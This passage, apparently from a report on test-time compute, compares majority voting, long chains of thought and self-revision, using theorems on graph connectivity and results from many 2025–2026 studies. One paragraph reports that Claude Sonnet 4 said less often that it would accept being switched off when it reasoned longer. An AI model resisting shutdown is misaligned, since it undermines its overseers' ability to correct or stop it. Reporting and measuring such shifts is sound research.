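Only GPT-5.2's gain with five samples is statistically significant. Claude's drop could easily be chance (p = 0.58). Each chain is generated without access to the others, so a chain in a group of five should be no different from one produced alone. This counts against Mehta's suggestion that Claude overthinks, second-guessing correct first answers when it has to produce several chains.

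The experiment may also have measured something other than mathematical ability. In 2022, a version of GPT-3 reached 78% on GSM8K with 40 votes, so it is surprising that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 would score no better with one chain. Mehta cut responses off at 1,024 tokens and took the last number in the text when no standard answer format appeared. Either choice could have turned correct solutions into errors. In the one-sample run, 27% of chains gave a different answer from the one Claude gave without reasoning. The share was 89% with five samples and 66% with twenty. It should not depend on the number of independent chains, so something else probably changed between the runs. The results are therefore weak evidence that voting harms Claude.

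The evidence that voting does harm is stronger for questions that a model usually gets wrong. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) tested voting with 64 samples per question on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Compared with a single sample, voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

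The two findings are compatible because the losses and gains differ in size. If a model gives the correct answer in 15% of samples and a wrong answer usually wins the vote, voting can lower accuracy on that question by at most 15 points. If the correct answer is the most common one, at 40% of samples, voting can raise accuracy by up to 60 points. A few large gains can therefore outweigh many small losses and raise the average slightly. Both models are small and do not use long reasoning, so the exact shares may not apply to current systems.

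With very small models and few samples, chance causes additional harm. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two models with at most a billion parameters, each in a standard and a compressed version, on two mathematics tests. It compared a five-sample vote with a single chain that takes the most probable token at each step. The vote turned a correct answer into a wrong one on 3% to 10.5% of the problems. In seven of the eight settings, it corrected more answers than it spoiled, and accuracy rose by 1.5 to 7 percentage points. In the eighth, a compressed Qwen model on MATH-500, accuracy fell from 12.5% to 9.5%. In 80% to 90% of the harmful votes, the winning answer came from at most two of the five samples. Such narrow wins don't reliably identify the answer the model gives most often, so this harm can occur even on questions where a larger vote would be right.

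A large majority doesn't prove an answer correct either. In Ding's *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), 53 participants drew 50 samples per question, 265,000 in total. Althoubi reports from that study that GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the GPQA questions where more than 80% of its samples agreed. Some of this agreement came from the position of the options, since majority accuracy fell from 50% to 29% after shuffling. The participants did not record exact model versions, so the 48% is approximate, but Ding found similar overconfidence in a smaller check on Claude models up to Opus 4.7.

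Agreement between runs can still help an operator decide when to trust an answer. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) covers AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. A majority vote over three runs raised accuracy by at most two percentage points, with GPT-5 going from 79.6% to 80.1% and Gemini 3 Pro from 72.2% to 72.3%. Accepting an answer only when all three runs agreed worked better for three of the four models. It raised their accuracy to 87–88% on the tasks they answered, but left 38% to 46% of the tasks unanswered. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose only to 73.4%, because its runs often agreed on a wrong answer.

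## What a long chain can do that many short ones cannot

Majority voting can only choose among answers that separate chains have reached. On some questions, a short chain can reach the right answer only by luck, because the solution takes more consecutive steps than the chain can fit. Adding more short chains then helps little or not at all, while a single chain that is long enough can be right every time.

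### Why some problems need written steps

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which produce each token by passing numbers through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer works on the output of the one below, so a model with 60 layers can do at most 60 rounds of work in a row before it has to choose a token, however hard the question is. Each round can include a vast number of simultaneous calculations, but the layers limit how many can run in sequence, each depending on the one before. Computer scientists call the length of this sequence depth.

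Attention to earlier tokens doesn't remove this limit, because each layer can use only what lower layers computed for those tokens. A result from the top layer can reach the bottom layer only if the model writes it as a token and reads it at the next step. A chain of 1,000 tokens can therefore run through up to 60,000 layers in a row. Ten such chains use ten times as much computation, but each is still limited to 60,000 layers in a row. This may be why the rows of dots in the experiment by Wei and colleagues did not help, because they added computation but carried no intermediate results forward.

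Depth matters much more for some problems than for others. To add up a list of numbers, a model could in principle look up all of them at once and combine them in a few rounds. But in a treasure hunt where each clue gives only the location of the next, nobody can read the tenth clue before finding the ninth.

### A theorem about connected points

*Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) turned this difference into a theorem about voting. The task uses a graph, a set of points (nodes) with lines (edges) joining some of them. The model receives a list of edges in random order, with the nodes numbered at random, along with a starting node s and two candidates, t₁ and t₂. Exactly one candidate is connected to s, directly or through other nodes, and the model has to name it. A guess is right half the time. A chain can prove which candidate is correct by writing out a path to it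 from s.

For graphs with n nodes, the theorem has two parts:

- One chain whose length grows as a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, can answer every question of this kind.
- If chains have a fixed length, however large the graph, then a vote over any fixed power of n such chains stays near chance on some graphs. For infinitely many values of n, there is a graph on which the vote is right with probability below 1/2 + 1/n.

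The first part holds because a chain can serve as working memory. A transformer with enough room can carry out any ordinary algorithm by writing down each intermediate state. Breadth-first search, for example, solves this task by listing the neighbours of s, then their neighbours, and so on until it reaches a candidate.

The second part compares transformers with circuits. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows at most as a power of the input size. Each gate computes AND, OR, NOT or the majority of its inputs. Earlier work had shown that such a circuit can closely approximate how a transformer with limited numerical precision computes one token. Writing 50 tokens amounts to stacking 50 of these circuits, which still gives a fixed number of layers. Running many chains side by side makes the circuit wider but no deeper,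 and the vote adds only one majority gate.

Choosing words at random does not change this, because we can build a suitable set of random choices into the circuit in advance. So if voting over short chains reliably beat chance on every graph, TC⁰ circuits could solve the connectivity task.

Mirtaheri and colleagues assume that TC⁰ does not contain L, the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only with the logarithm of the input size. That is enough memory to keep track of a few positions. In a graph with a million nodes, for instance, 20 bits can store the number of the current node. Fixed-depth circuits for connectivity would yield fixed-depth circuits for every other problem in L. The assumption therefore implies that no fixed number of rounds is enough to solve connectivity on graphs of every size, even with a huge amount of parallel work in each round.

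### The assumption in late 2026

This is a common conjecture that still appears to be neither proved nor refuted, but common conjectures have become somewhat less reassuring. In October 2026, OpenAI published a refutation of the exponential time hypothesis, which held that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes the hypothesis as the basis for many other hardness results. The theorem about chains does not use the hypothesis. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that after the refutation he lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP, the field's most famous conjecture, only from 97% to 95%.

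Other results from the same autumn are related to the question but do not settle it. The release that Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) describes includes a proof that random choices give a machine with logarithmic memory no extra power. That proof compares L with randomised versions of itself, but the theorem needs a comparison with fixed-depth circuits. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, which concerns circuits that add and multiply. According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), this does not provide a technique for separating traditional complexity classes, and TC⁰ and L are such classes.

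Threshold circuits, whose gates compare a weighted sum of their inputs with a cutoff, are hard to analyse even when they are very shallow. Chen, Tal and Wang (2026), in *Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits*, study circuits with only two layers, for which the best earlier results ruled out circuits with fewer than about n² gates. Proving the assumption would require ruling out circuits with n^k gates for every fixed k and every fixed number of layers.

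If the assumption turned out to be false, the proof that voting fails would no longer hold. Short chains might still fail, because transformers may be unable to imitate every circuit in TC⁰, or may never learn to do so in training. The part of the theorem about the long chain does not depend on the assumption.

Even when the theorem is true, it guarantees failure only on some graphs, which need not be typical, and it covers only chains of fixed length, not chains that grow slowly with the graph. A fixed number of layers can also be enough to follow long paths in a graph of moderate size. A parallel procedure can record where two steps lead from every node, then four, then eight, and so cover about 1,000 steps in ten rounds. A model with dozens of layers has enough depth for this in principle. If it fails on a graph with a few dozen nodes, that is probably because it hasn't learned such a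 method.

### Two paths and a missing link

To study chains that are short but not fixed in length, Mirtaheri and colleagues replaced the transformer with a simpler procedure that queries one node at a time and gets back that node's neighbours. The number of queries stands in for the length of the chain. This is an idealisation, because they argue but do not prove that transformers tend to make only local steps of this kind.

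In the first example, the graph is two separate paths with L nodes each. The start s is at one end of the first path. One candidate is at the other end of that path, and the second candidate is at an end of the second path. Walking along the path from s takes L − 1 queries and always gives the right answer. With at most (L − 2)/2 queries, accuracy is exactly one half.

When L = 12, making 11 queries guarantees success, while making 5 does not help at all. With the two paths side by side, there are 11 gaps between neighbouring positions. Each query shows the edges on both sides of one node, so it covers at most two gaps. Five queries cover at most ten, which leaves at least one gap where the procedure has seen neither path's edge.

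Even given every edge outside that gap, the procedure could not determine whether the two paths continue straight across it or swap sides. One possibility connects s to t₁ and the other connects it to t₂, and both are equally likely because the nodes are numbered at random.

If each chain ends in an independent guess, Condorcet's p is exactly one half, so a vote over 1,001 chains does no better than a single chain. The chains may have explored different parts of the graph, and together they may even have covered every edge. Someone who read them all could combine the pieces and find the answer, but the vote uses only the guesses.

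### Wrong turns on a bridge graph

On the two paths, a short chain fails because it cannot cover the distance. Mirtaheri and colleagues designed a second kind of graph, the bridge graph, on which a chain usually fails even when it is long enough to contain the shortest route.

A bridge graph has d stages in a row. Each stage starts at an intersection with three paths: a three-edge route to the next intersection, a five-edge route to the same place, and a dead end. The question uses two identical copies of the graph with randomly numbered nodes. The start node s is at the beginning of one copy, and the candidates are the nodes at the far ends of both.

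Suppose a chain has room only for the shortest path, and the model cannot tell in advance which route is which. At s it has three routes to choose from, so it picks the short one with probability 1/3. At each later intersection there are four unexplored routes, because the one that it did not take on the previous stage also leads back from there. The probability of tracing the whole shortest path is therefore

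P(shortest path) = 1 / (3 · 4<sup>d−1</sup>)

With five stages, this chance is 1 in 768. The chance of a correct answer is much higher, since a chain that gets lost can still guess between the two candidates. If lost chains guess at random, overall accuracy is 1/2 + 1/1,536, or about 50.07%.

The correct answer is therefore the one a chain is most likely to give, and with enough chains the vote will find it. The table shows how many chains the vote needs for 95% accuracy, assuming that lost chains guess independently. It also shows how many it takes with a verifier that recognises a complete path and returns its answer, or guesses if there is none.

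| Stages | Chance of tracing the shortest path | Chains needed with a verifier | Chains needed with a majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 12 | 27 | about 390 |
| 3 | 1 in 48 | 110 | about 6,200 |
| 4 | 1 in 192 | 441 | about 100,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 768 | 1,768 | about 1.6 million |

Each additional stage multiplies the number of chains needed by about 4 with a verifier and by about 16 with a majority vote. The factor is 16 for voting because each stage cuts the correct answer's lead to a quarter of what it was, and the number of votes needed grows with the inverse square of the lead.

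A chain with room to explore avoids this growth because it can follow one route, return to an earlier intersection when it gets stuck, and try another. With five stages, each copy of the graph has about 50 nodes, so a chain that lists each node once, when first reached, is only about three times as long as the 16-node shortest path. Matching that one chain would take 1,768 verified chains or 1.6 million votes.

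Mirtaheri and colleagues also prove a general version for procedures that start at s and query only nodes they have already found. The result applies to bridge graphs without dead ends, where the long route at each stage is twice the length of the short one. By their bounds, on a graph with 200 stages, a budget 1.2 times the length of the shortest path gives at most 50.3% accuracy. Doubling that budget makes an accuracy of at least 98% possible.

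### Tests on small and large models

Real transformers might get around these obstacles, so Mirtaheri and colleagues trained small four-layer ones to solve bridge graphs. They gave each model the same amount of training text but taught it one of three styles of reasoning. Some models learned to write only the shortest path, and others learned to write a path that could include long routes. The rest learned to write out a depth-first search, including its wrong turns, in which they followed each route as far as possible before trying another.

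The researchers counted a chain as successful only if it traced a valid connection from s to a candidate. On graphs with five stages, the search model always succeeded, the path model succeeded 11.16% of the time, and the shortest-path model never did. At different depths, the shortest-path model's success rate closely followed the formula above, so it was apparently choosing routes at random. It was trained only on perfect solutions and could not recover from a wrong turn, even with room for a longer chain.

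With a verifier, accuracy over many short chains rose about as quickly as it would if the attempts were independent, and the number of chains needed for high accuracy grew exponentially with depth. Accuracy rose more slowly with majority voting. These results agree with the arithmetic in the table, though the researchers can't rule out that a better training method would produce a better short-chain model.

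Two further experiments show how length can make up for limited depth. In the first, even smaller models, with two layers, failed on deeper graphs when they listed each node only once, but succeeded when they also wrote out the steps back from dead ends. The second used reinforcement learning to train the path model on its own successful chains, using graphs with three stages. After four rounds, its success rate had risen from 21.16% to 92.02%. Its chains also grew longer as it learned to backtrack, which its original training examples had never shown.

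The researchers then tested three reasoning models with about 32 billion parameters each: Qwen3-32B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and s1-32B. They used 32 random numberings of a small bridge graph with two stages and no dead ends, and generated up to 64 chains for each. To vary the length, they cut each chain off at regular points, up to 4,096 tokens, and made the model choose between the two candidates.

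All three models did little better than chance until their chains reached roughly 1,000 tokens. Voting over shorter chains helped little, but it became useful once single chains were better than chance. Results were similar on two separate paths. The models spent much of the first 1,000 tokens describing a general approach before they began to search, so the threshold partly reflects their habits. A chain cut off during its introduction is also a poor substitute for one that a model has deliberately kept short. With training or instructions to be brief, the same models might need fewer tokens before they start searching.

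Mirtaheri and colleagues report that, for the small search model, one longer chain always beat several shorter ones with the same total number of tokens. In their discussion, however, they conclude that once chains are long enough, it is better to use extra tokens on parallel chains, because further length helps less and less.

The difference may come from what limits each model. A longer chain helps the small search model until its search is complete. A large model that has had time to search can still make a mistake, and several attempts may then help more than a longer chain.

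### Keeping a running total

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models carry out long sequences of simple arithmetic steps. Each model had a dictionary that assigned common five-letter words whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one or more words and had to add their numbers to a running total. If "river" is 34 and "stone" is −12, the total after both is 22. Because the model was given both the numbers and the procedure, it could fail only in carrying out the steps.

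One experiment compared voting with written reasoning by giving Gemma3 12B two words per turn and asking for a new total each time. In one condition, the model wrote a chain of thought before each total. In the other, it answered directly, and the researchers took the most common answer from enough samples to use about as many tokens as the chain. Voting did only slightly better than a single direct answer, and worse than both the chain of thought and a larger model that answered directly.

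The comparison is direct evidence that the same number of tokens can have very different effects, although it covers only one fairly small model. The weak result may have occurred because the model's most common direct answer was often wrong.

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many words a model could handle in a single turn and still give the right total at least 80% of the time. Without a chain of reasoning, none of the models managed more than six, including DeepSeek-V3, which has about 670 billion parameters. Its reasoning version, DeepSeek-R1, managed more than 100. GPT-5 reached 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. These models are from 2025, so the exact limits are out of date, but the gap between direct answers and written reasoning was very large.

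This gap does not come from a theoretical limit on transformers. Adding a list of numbers is in TC⁰, so a transformer with a fixed number of layers could in principle learn to do it without writing anything. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with multiplication of 2 × 2 matrices. Researchers generally believe that long products of matrices need more depth than TC⁰ allows. Without a chain, the models could not multiply even two matrices, but written reasoning let them compute much longer products.

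However, multiplying two small matrices takes a fixed, modest number of operations, so the theoretical limit cannot explain their failure at that point either. Both tests show what these models had learned to do without written steps, and Sinha and colleagues note that training on the specific task could change the results.

### How far this applies to ordinary questions

The connectivity tasks are designed to make a short chain almost useless. Random numbering prevents the model from recalling an answer or judging which candidate is more plausible, and a partial search reveals almost nothing. Short chains usually do better on ordinary questions, where a model may remember a relevant fact, rule out an option or estimate the size of the answer. A chain that misses some of the reasoning can still favour the right answer, which is enough for a vote to help.

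Self-consistency produced large gains on school mathematics in 2022, which confirms that short chains often contain enough steps. Voting could not have helped if each chain's answer had been a guess. Sinha and colleagues also contrast their result with earlier work that found parallel sampling highly competitive on mathematics and common-sense questions.

The theorem also uses "short" differently from everyday speech. Serial reasoning has an advantage only while the chain is too short for the steps the question requires. A chain of a few hundred tokens has ample room for the two calculations in the cafeteria problem, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a benefit from making it longer.

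Graph search is also convenient because the path a chain takes to a candidate proves that the answer is correct, and the model can then stop. Many questions offer no such proof, so a model can keep reasoning past a good answer or build on an early mistake.

It is also hard to tell how many steps in an ordinary question must be done in sequence. Researchers can calculate this number for a bridge graph, but for a contest problem or a legal case they can only see how long the written solutions are. A long solution may consist mostly of separate parts that a model could work out in any order.

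## Where longer reasoning stops helping or does harm

A model can go on reasoning for any length of time if it has no proof that shows when to stop. Whether the extra text helps depends partly on what made the chain longer.

### Three ways to lengthen a chain

Training can teach a model to reason for longer without being prompted to. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an open model from 2025, was trained with reinforcement learning, and its chains grew longer as its accuracy rose, though it also learned when to end them.

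Forced continuation extends a chain that the model was about to end. The software blocks the end-of-reasoning marker and adds the word "Wait", and the model continues from there. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced this method with a model trained on only 1,000 questions with worked reasoning.

In critique and revision, the operator asks the model to reconsider its finished answer. The model receives no new evidence, such as search results or test output, so any improvement has to come from reviewing its own work.

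The s1 model's accuracy rises with the length of its chains, much as o1's does, but Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, traced most of s1's rise to chains that the software had cut short. A low length limit forces the model to answer before it has finished reasoning, and raising the limit lets it finish more often. Wu found the same pattern in four models, two of which had never been trained on long chains. Curves of this kind show that interrupting a model lowers its accuracy, but not that the model would gain from continuing past the point where it would normally stop.

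### When a second look pays

Suppose a model answers a share p of the questions correctly and then revises every answer. Revision repairs a share r of the wrong answers and damages a share d of the correct ones. The wrong answers make up 1 − p of the total, so revision gains (1 − p)r and loses pd:

change in accuracy = (1 − p)r − pd

The change is positive only if r is greater than p(r + d), which means that revision helps only when

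p < r / (r + d)

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) uses the first formula to analyse 29 open models on three tests. Two of the results show why starting accuracy matters so much. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about a short text.

| | Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K | Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ |
|---|---|---|
| First answers correct (p) | 230 of 1,319 (17.4%) | 2,921 of 3,270 (89.3%) |
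| Wrong answers repaired (r) | 381 of 1,089 (35.0%) | 122 of 349 (35.0%) |
| Correct answers damaged (d) | 44 of 230 (19.1%) | 159 of 2,921 (5.4%) |
| Break-even accuracy, r/(r + d) | 65% | 87% |
| Change in accuracy | +25.5 points | −1.1 points |

Both models corrected 35% of their wrong answers. The larger model changed a much smaller share of its correct answers to wrong ones, but its accuracy still fell because it started with eight times as many correct answers as wrong ones.

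The first gain may overstate the benefit of longer reasoning, because the starting score of 17% looks low. Llama-3-8B, an earlier model of the same size, solved 77% of GSM8K problems with one sample in the data from Brown and colleagues. This gap suggests that something about the set-up held back the first answers, and the second pass may have partly undone that.

Across all the models, revising every answer lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, a test of causal inference. Zhang gave 11 models five different instructions for revising the same BoolQ answers. All five lowered average accuracy, and a neutral request lowered it least. Pressing the models harder to switch produced more additional errors than additional corrections.

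An operator can also ask for revision again and again. If r and d stay the same, accuracy after one more round is

p<sub>t+1</sub> = p<sub>t</sub>(1 − d) + (1 − p<sub>t</sub>)r

Each round of revision multiplies the distance between the current accuracy and the break-even point, r/(r + d), by 1 − r − d, so with repeated revision accuracy settles at that point wherever it starts. With the rates in the table, the small model would rise from 17% to 43%, 55% and 60% in three rounds and level off at 65%. The large model would fall gradually from 89% to 87%. These are projections, since Zhang measured only one round.

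Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived this result and tested it on eight models. They built on *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024), which separates a model's ability to keep its correct answers from its ability to repair wrong ones. They measured the rates of both in a single round and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds fairly closely. When they changed the starting accuracy, the final accuracy stayed the same.

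They also gave models a perfect checker that protected every correct answer. With d = 0, the break-even accuracy is 100%, and accuracy rose towards it. The share of wrong answers is then multiplied by 1 − r each round, so it shrinks just as the chance that every sample is wrong shrinks with repeated sampling. But the formula assumes r is the same for every wrong answer, and an answer that the model has no chance of repairing stays wrong however many rounds it gets.

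### What "Wait" adds

Forced continuation raised the s1 model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 50% to 57%, or about two more problems solved. Muennighoff and colleagues found that the benefit levelled off at around six continuations. Adding "Wait" too often could send the model into repetitive loops, and its context window, the amount of text it can process at once, also limited the chain's length.

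Wu examined individual answers and found that the s1 model solved one of two difficult problems with one "Wait" and only the other with two. Its score rose at the fourth "Wait" and fell at the fifth. To illustrate the same effect, a model asked whether 9.11 or 9.8 is larger first picks 9.11, switches to 9.8 after one "Wait", and returns to 9.11 after the next. Someone who already knew the answer could stop the model at the right moment, but nothing in the chain shows when that is.

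More often, nothing changes at all. Wu ran four other models on the same exam and added "Wait" twice.

| Model | First answer correct | After one "Wait" | After two | Answers unchanged by the first "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.3% | 30% | 30% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.3% | 14.4% | 15.6% | 85.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 15.6% | 16.7% | 18.9% | 70% |
| R1-distill-Qwen-32B | 77.8% | 77.8% | 77.8% | 98.9% |

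The last model is the only one of the four with both long reasoning and high accuracy, and it gained nothing. Its repair and damage rates in the formula were both close to zero. DeepSeek-V3 often wrote that it would check its work and then repeated the same text. After the second "Wait", 87% of its responses were word-for-word copies of the previous ones.

Choosing words more randomly made such copies rarer but usually lowered accuracy. At the highest randomness setting, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-72B's first answers fell from 15.6% to 1.7%.

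Muennighoff and colleagues also found that longer samples were more often wrong, but this doesn't show that length caused the errors. They suggest that short chains tend to be on the right track from the start, while long ones may contain an early mistake followed by attempts to recover from it. The extra length would then be a result of the mistake. To find out whether longer reasoning does harm, researchers have to vary the length and measure how accuracy changes.

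### Tasks on which longer reasoning does worse

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, compared shorter and longer chains of thought in nine reasoning models, including Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1. In the controlled condition, they asked for different amounts of reasoning, from none up to thousands of tokens for most models. In the natural condition, they let the model choose how long to reason, drew five responses per question and compared the shorter ones with the longer ones. The natural comparison holds the question constant, but a response can still be long because it went wrong, so the controlled results are better evidence that length does harm.

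The simplest task was counting. A prompt might begin "You have an apple and an orange" and end by asking how many fruits there are, with irrelevant statements about probability in between. The answer was always two. Claude Opus 4 was nearly perfect without reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as its chains grew longer. When the irrelevant material was computer code, accuracy fell to about 80% in the controlled condition. The chains often included the simple answer but then returned to the distracting details.

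Nearly all the short answers were right, so longer reasoning could hardly raise accuracy but could lower it. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell further, from 70% to 30% with five distracting statements, but only in the natural condition, so it is unclear whether the longer chains caused its errors.

OpenAI's models mostly ignored the distractions, but a question that resembled a well-known problem could mislead them. One prompt gave the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, then asked how many rooms there were, to which the answer is one. Models recognised the birthday paradox and applied its mathematics. In the controlled condition, o3 did better when extra distractions made the paradox harder to recognise.

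A third task was to predict students' grades from facts such as their study time, sleep and stress. Study time was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 with the real grades. With more reasoning, Claude Opus 4's predictions depended less on study time and more on sleep and stress, which were plausible but weaker predictors, and the predictions became less accurate. The effect varied between models. It was largely corrected by showing them 8 or 16 real students with their grades, which provided evidence about which facts mattered.

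The researchers also used 200 logic puzzles in which clues determine who has which property. In the natural condition, longer responses were less accurate for all three models named above. The shortest responses worked through the clues in order, while the longest kept testing possibilities and revisiting earlier deductions. Results were mixed in the controlled condition, where Claude Opus 4 lost accuracy at medium lengths but recovered at longer ones. The long chains on these puzzles may therefore also have been a result of a bad start rather than the cause of the lower accuracy.

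The researchers also asked models whether they would accept being switched off. Claude Sonnet 4 expressed willingness in 60% of its responses when it reasoned briefly and 47% when it reasoned at length. For o3 the share rose slightly, from 72% to 76%, and most of the other safety tests showed no clear trend. These questions have no correct answer, so the results show a change in what the model says about itself rather than a loss of accuracy.

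Gema and colleagues designed their tasks to expose failures, and the same nine models remained highly accurate on standard arithmetic tests when they reasoned for longer. Newer models have since replaced them, so the percentages may be out of date. The experiments still show that longer reasoning can lower accuracy even when the question is trivial and the model has ample room to answer.

### Keeping long chains from getting stuck

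Two methods from 2026 aim to make long chains more useful without retraining the model. One removes material that could misdirect the reasoning, and the other brings in a second model when the first stops producing new ideas.

*Thinking Long, but Short* (Metel, Cui and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that shorter reasoning tends to be more accurate. Its method, Min-Seek, adds "Wait" repeatedly, as in forced continuation, but keeps only the question, the first stretch of reasoning and the shortest later stretch in the model's stored record. The model can use only these when it writes the next stretch. Useful ideas from a deleted stretch can survive if a later stretch has repeated them.

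The experiments used two small reasoning models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and five sets of mathematics, science and general questions. Ordinary forced continuation worked best with two extra rounds, which raised average accuracy by 7% and 9% relative to the models' normal scores. More rounds brought smaller gains or none. With Min-Seek and a limit of 100 rounds or more, the gains were about 14% for the smaller model and at least 9.5% for the larger one.

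Min-Seek thus made accuracy much less sensitive to the number of rounds, which an operator would otherwise have to guess. But the researchers ran each setting only once, and they stopped adding rounds after about 33,000 tokens, so Min-Seek's behaviour on much longer chains is unknown. The method also relies on the shortest stretch usually being right and never checks it. This could fail on a question with a tempting quick answer, such as the average-speed problem.

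In *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling*, Rance, Pizzati and colleagues (2026) studied how soon repeated revision stops producing new answers. They call a set of answers an attractor if the process rarely leaves it after reaching it. They tried 27 combinations of methods, models and tests, mostly of mathematics and games. In the first method, the model criticised and revised its answer. In the second, it summarised its work and started again from the summary. In the third, it repeatedly built new answers from groups of earlier ones.

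On average, 53.8% of runs reached an attractor within the first four steps, which is good if the attractor contains the correct answer. To find out how often it did not, the researchers compared pairs of runs on the same question. In 15.4% of the pairs in which both runs had reached an attractor, one attractor contained only wrong answers and the other contained the correct one. The researchers estimate that escaping attractors with only wrong answers could raise accuracy by at least 5.8 percentage points.

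Their remedy is to pick a model at random from a group of three at every step, since one model may not get stuck on the same answer as another. For gpt-oss-120b, mixing in two weaker models cut the share of runs that got stuck early from 53% to 32%. It also raised coverage 3.3 points above that of the same number of independent attempts, so the mixed chains were reaching some answers that parallel sampling missed. Serial revision with a single model had not consistently beaten independent attempts on this measure.

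Coverage includes questions on which a later step discards the correct answer. Mixing raised both d, the chance of leaving a correct answer, and r, the chance of leaving a wrong one, and a single strong model still had the best final accuracy. A schedule that balanced mixing against use of the strongest model improved final accuracy by only 2.2 and 2.3 points on two tests. Rance and colleagues did not test the most capable models.

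### Gains beyond the training budget

Models may also stop improving because training never taught them to use longer chains. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Forethought, 2026), James Tillman distinguishes models that improve with more computation only up to the most they used on a single task during training from models that keep improving beyond that amount. Tillman calls this continued improvement compute extrapolation.

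Suppose a developer trains a model on chains of up to 100,000 tokens. If the model cannot extrapolate to longer chains, it gains nothing from a million tokens unless the developer also trains it on many tasks of that length, which is expensive. A model that can extrapolate lets the developer train on shorter tasks and still use far more computation on one important problem. Tillman sets the baseline at the task size below which 99% of training computation falls, so that a few unusually long tasks do not distort the comparison.

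The Go program AlphaGo Zero had about 0.4 seconds per move in training and about a minute in tournaments, and it played better with the extra time. For language models, the clearest experiment Tillman cites is in *The Markovian Thinker*. The paper trained one model on ordinary chains of up to 24,000 tokens and another with its chunked method, which keeps only the last 4,000 tokens of reasoning at the start of each new chunk. On the 2025 AIME, the ordinary model levelled off at about 30% near its training limit. The chunked one was still improving at 128,000 tokens, where it scored about 35%.

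A second study, *Reasoning Cache*, trained a model to summarise its reasoning and continue from the summary. The model was trained on up to 16,000 tokens and kept improving up to half a million. When Rance and colleagues used the same procedure with models not trained for it, between 23% and 73% of the runs got stuck within four steps. The tests differ, but the contrast suggests that a model has to learn to write a useful summary and build on it. Chunks and summaries may not be essential, since Tillman also cites a study that extended the useful length 2.5 times without them.

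For commercial models, the evidence is indirect because companies do not publish how much computation they use per task in training. Tillman places the change around the end of 2025, when developers began training models to compact their own context by replacing a long record with a summary. During very long programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5 sometimes acted as if they had time limits that did not exist. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was still improving its copy of one program at the end of a billion-token budget, most of which it used to reread text. It had generated about two million tokens and compacted its context dozens of times.

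Tillman also cites Toby Ord's analysis of data from the UK AI Security Institute. Opus 4.5 needed about 370 times as many tokens, and Opus 4.6 about 46 times, to match the improvement people get from spending ten times as long on a task. These estimates are very uncertain, and other evidence is less favourable. OpenAI advertised GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as trained to compact its context, but the evaluator METR found that compaction did not enable the model to complete longer tasks.

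The controlled experiments show extrapolation in small models on mathematics, but the evidence for it in commercial models is limited to a few observations that better general ability could also explain. Tillman expects extrapolation to be easier in mathematics and computer security, where a model can recognise partial progress, than in fields where progress is hard to see. For example, a coding agent can run its code and find out which parts fail, but a model working on a vague question may have no comparable way to tell, even after a million tokens, whether its latest draft is better than its first.

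Majority voting has no such training limit, since it combines finished answers by a fixed rule. Tillman still expects poor returns from simple methods like this, because they often need an external verifier and don't add sequential reasoning steps. A plain vote needs no verifier, but it can only return the answer the model gives most often.

### Noticing an error

A model can correct a mistake in a long chain only if something in the chain prompts it to recheck the step where the mistake occurred. Zhang notes that earlier research treats finding a mistake and fixing one that has been pointed out as separate abilities, and that finding it is often harder.

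Making a model cautious about changing its answers doesn't by itself improve accuracy. When OLMo-3-7B reviewed its GSM8K answers under a rule that favoured keeping them, the same 533 answers were correct before and after. The effect of a review depends on whether the model changes right answers or wrong ones.

Zhang tried to automate this judgment with a gate, a small program that uses signs such as the model's confidence in its first answer to determine whether to request a revision. On BoolQ, Qwen2.5-7B scored 80.8% with its first answers, 72.3% when it revised all of them, and 86.0% with the gate. On Corr2Cause, revising every answer raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's score from 56.1% to 83.7%, but with the gate it stayed at 56.1%. Zhang treats the gate results as exploratory, partly because the surviving records do not establish that every test was independent of the gate's training.

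The standard for useful doubt rises with accuracy. Rearranging the break-even condition gives

r / d > p / (1 − p)

Revision helps a model that is right half the time if the model is more likely to correct a wrong answer than to spoil a right one. At 90% accuracy, the first probability has to be more than nine times the second, and at 98%, more than 49 times. A strong model can meet that standard when it has a reliable check, such as substituting a solution back into the equation or running a program. Without one, it has to tell its few wrong answers from its right ones using much the same judgment that produced them.

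## Comparisons at equal cost and why they disagree

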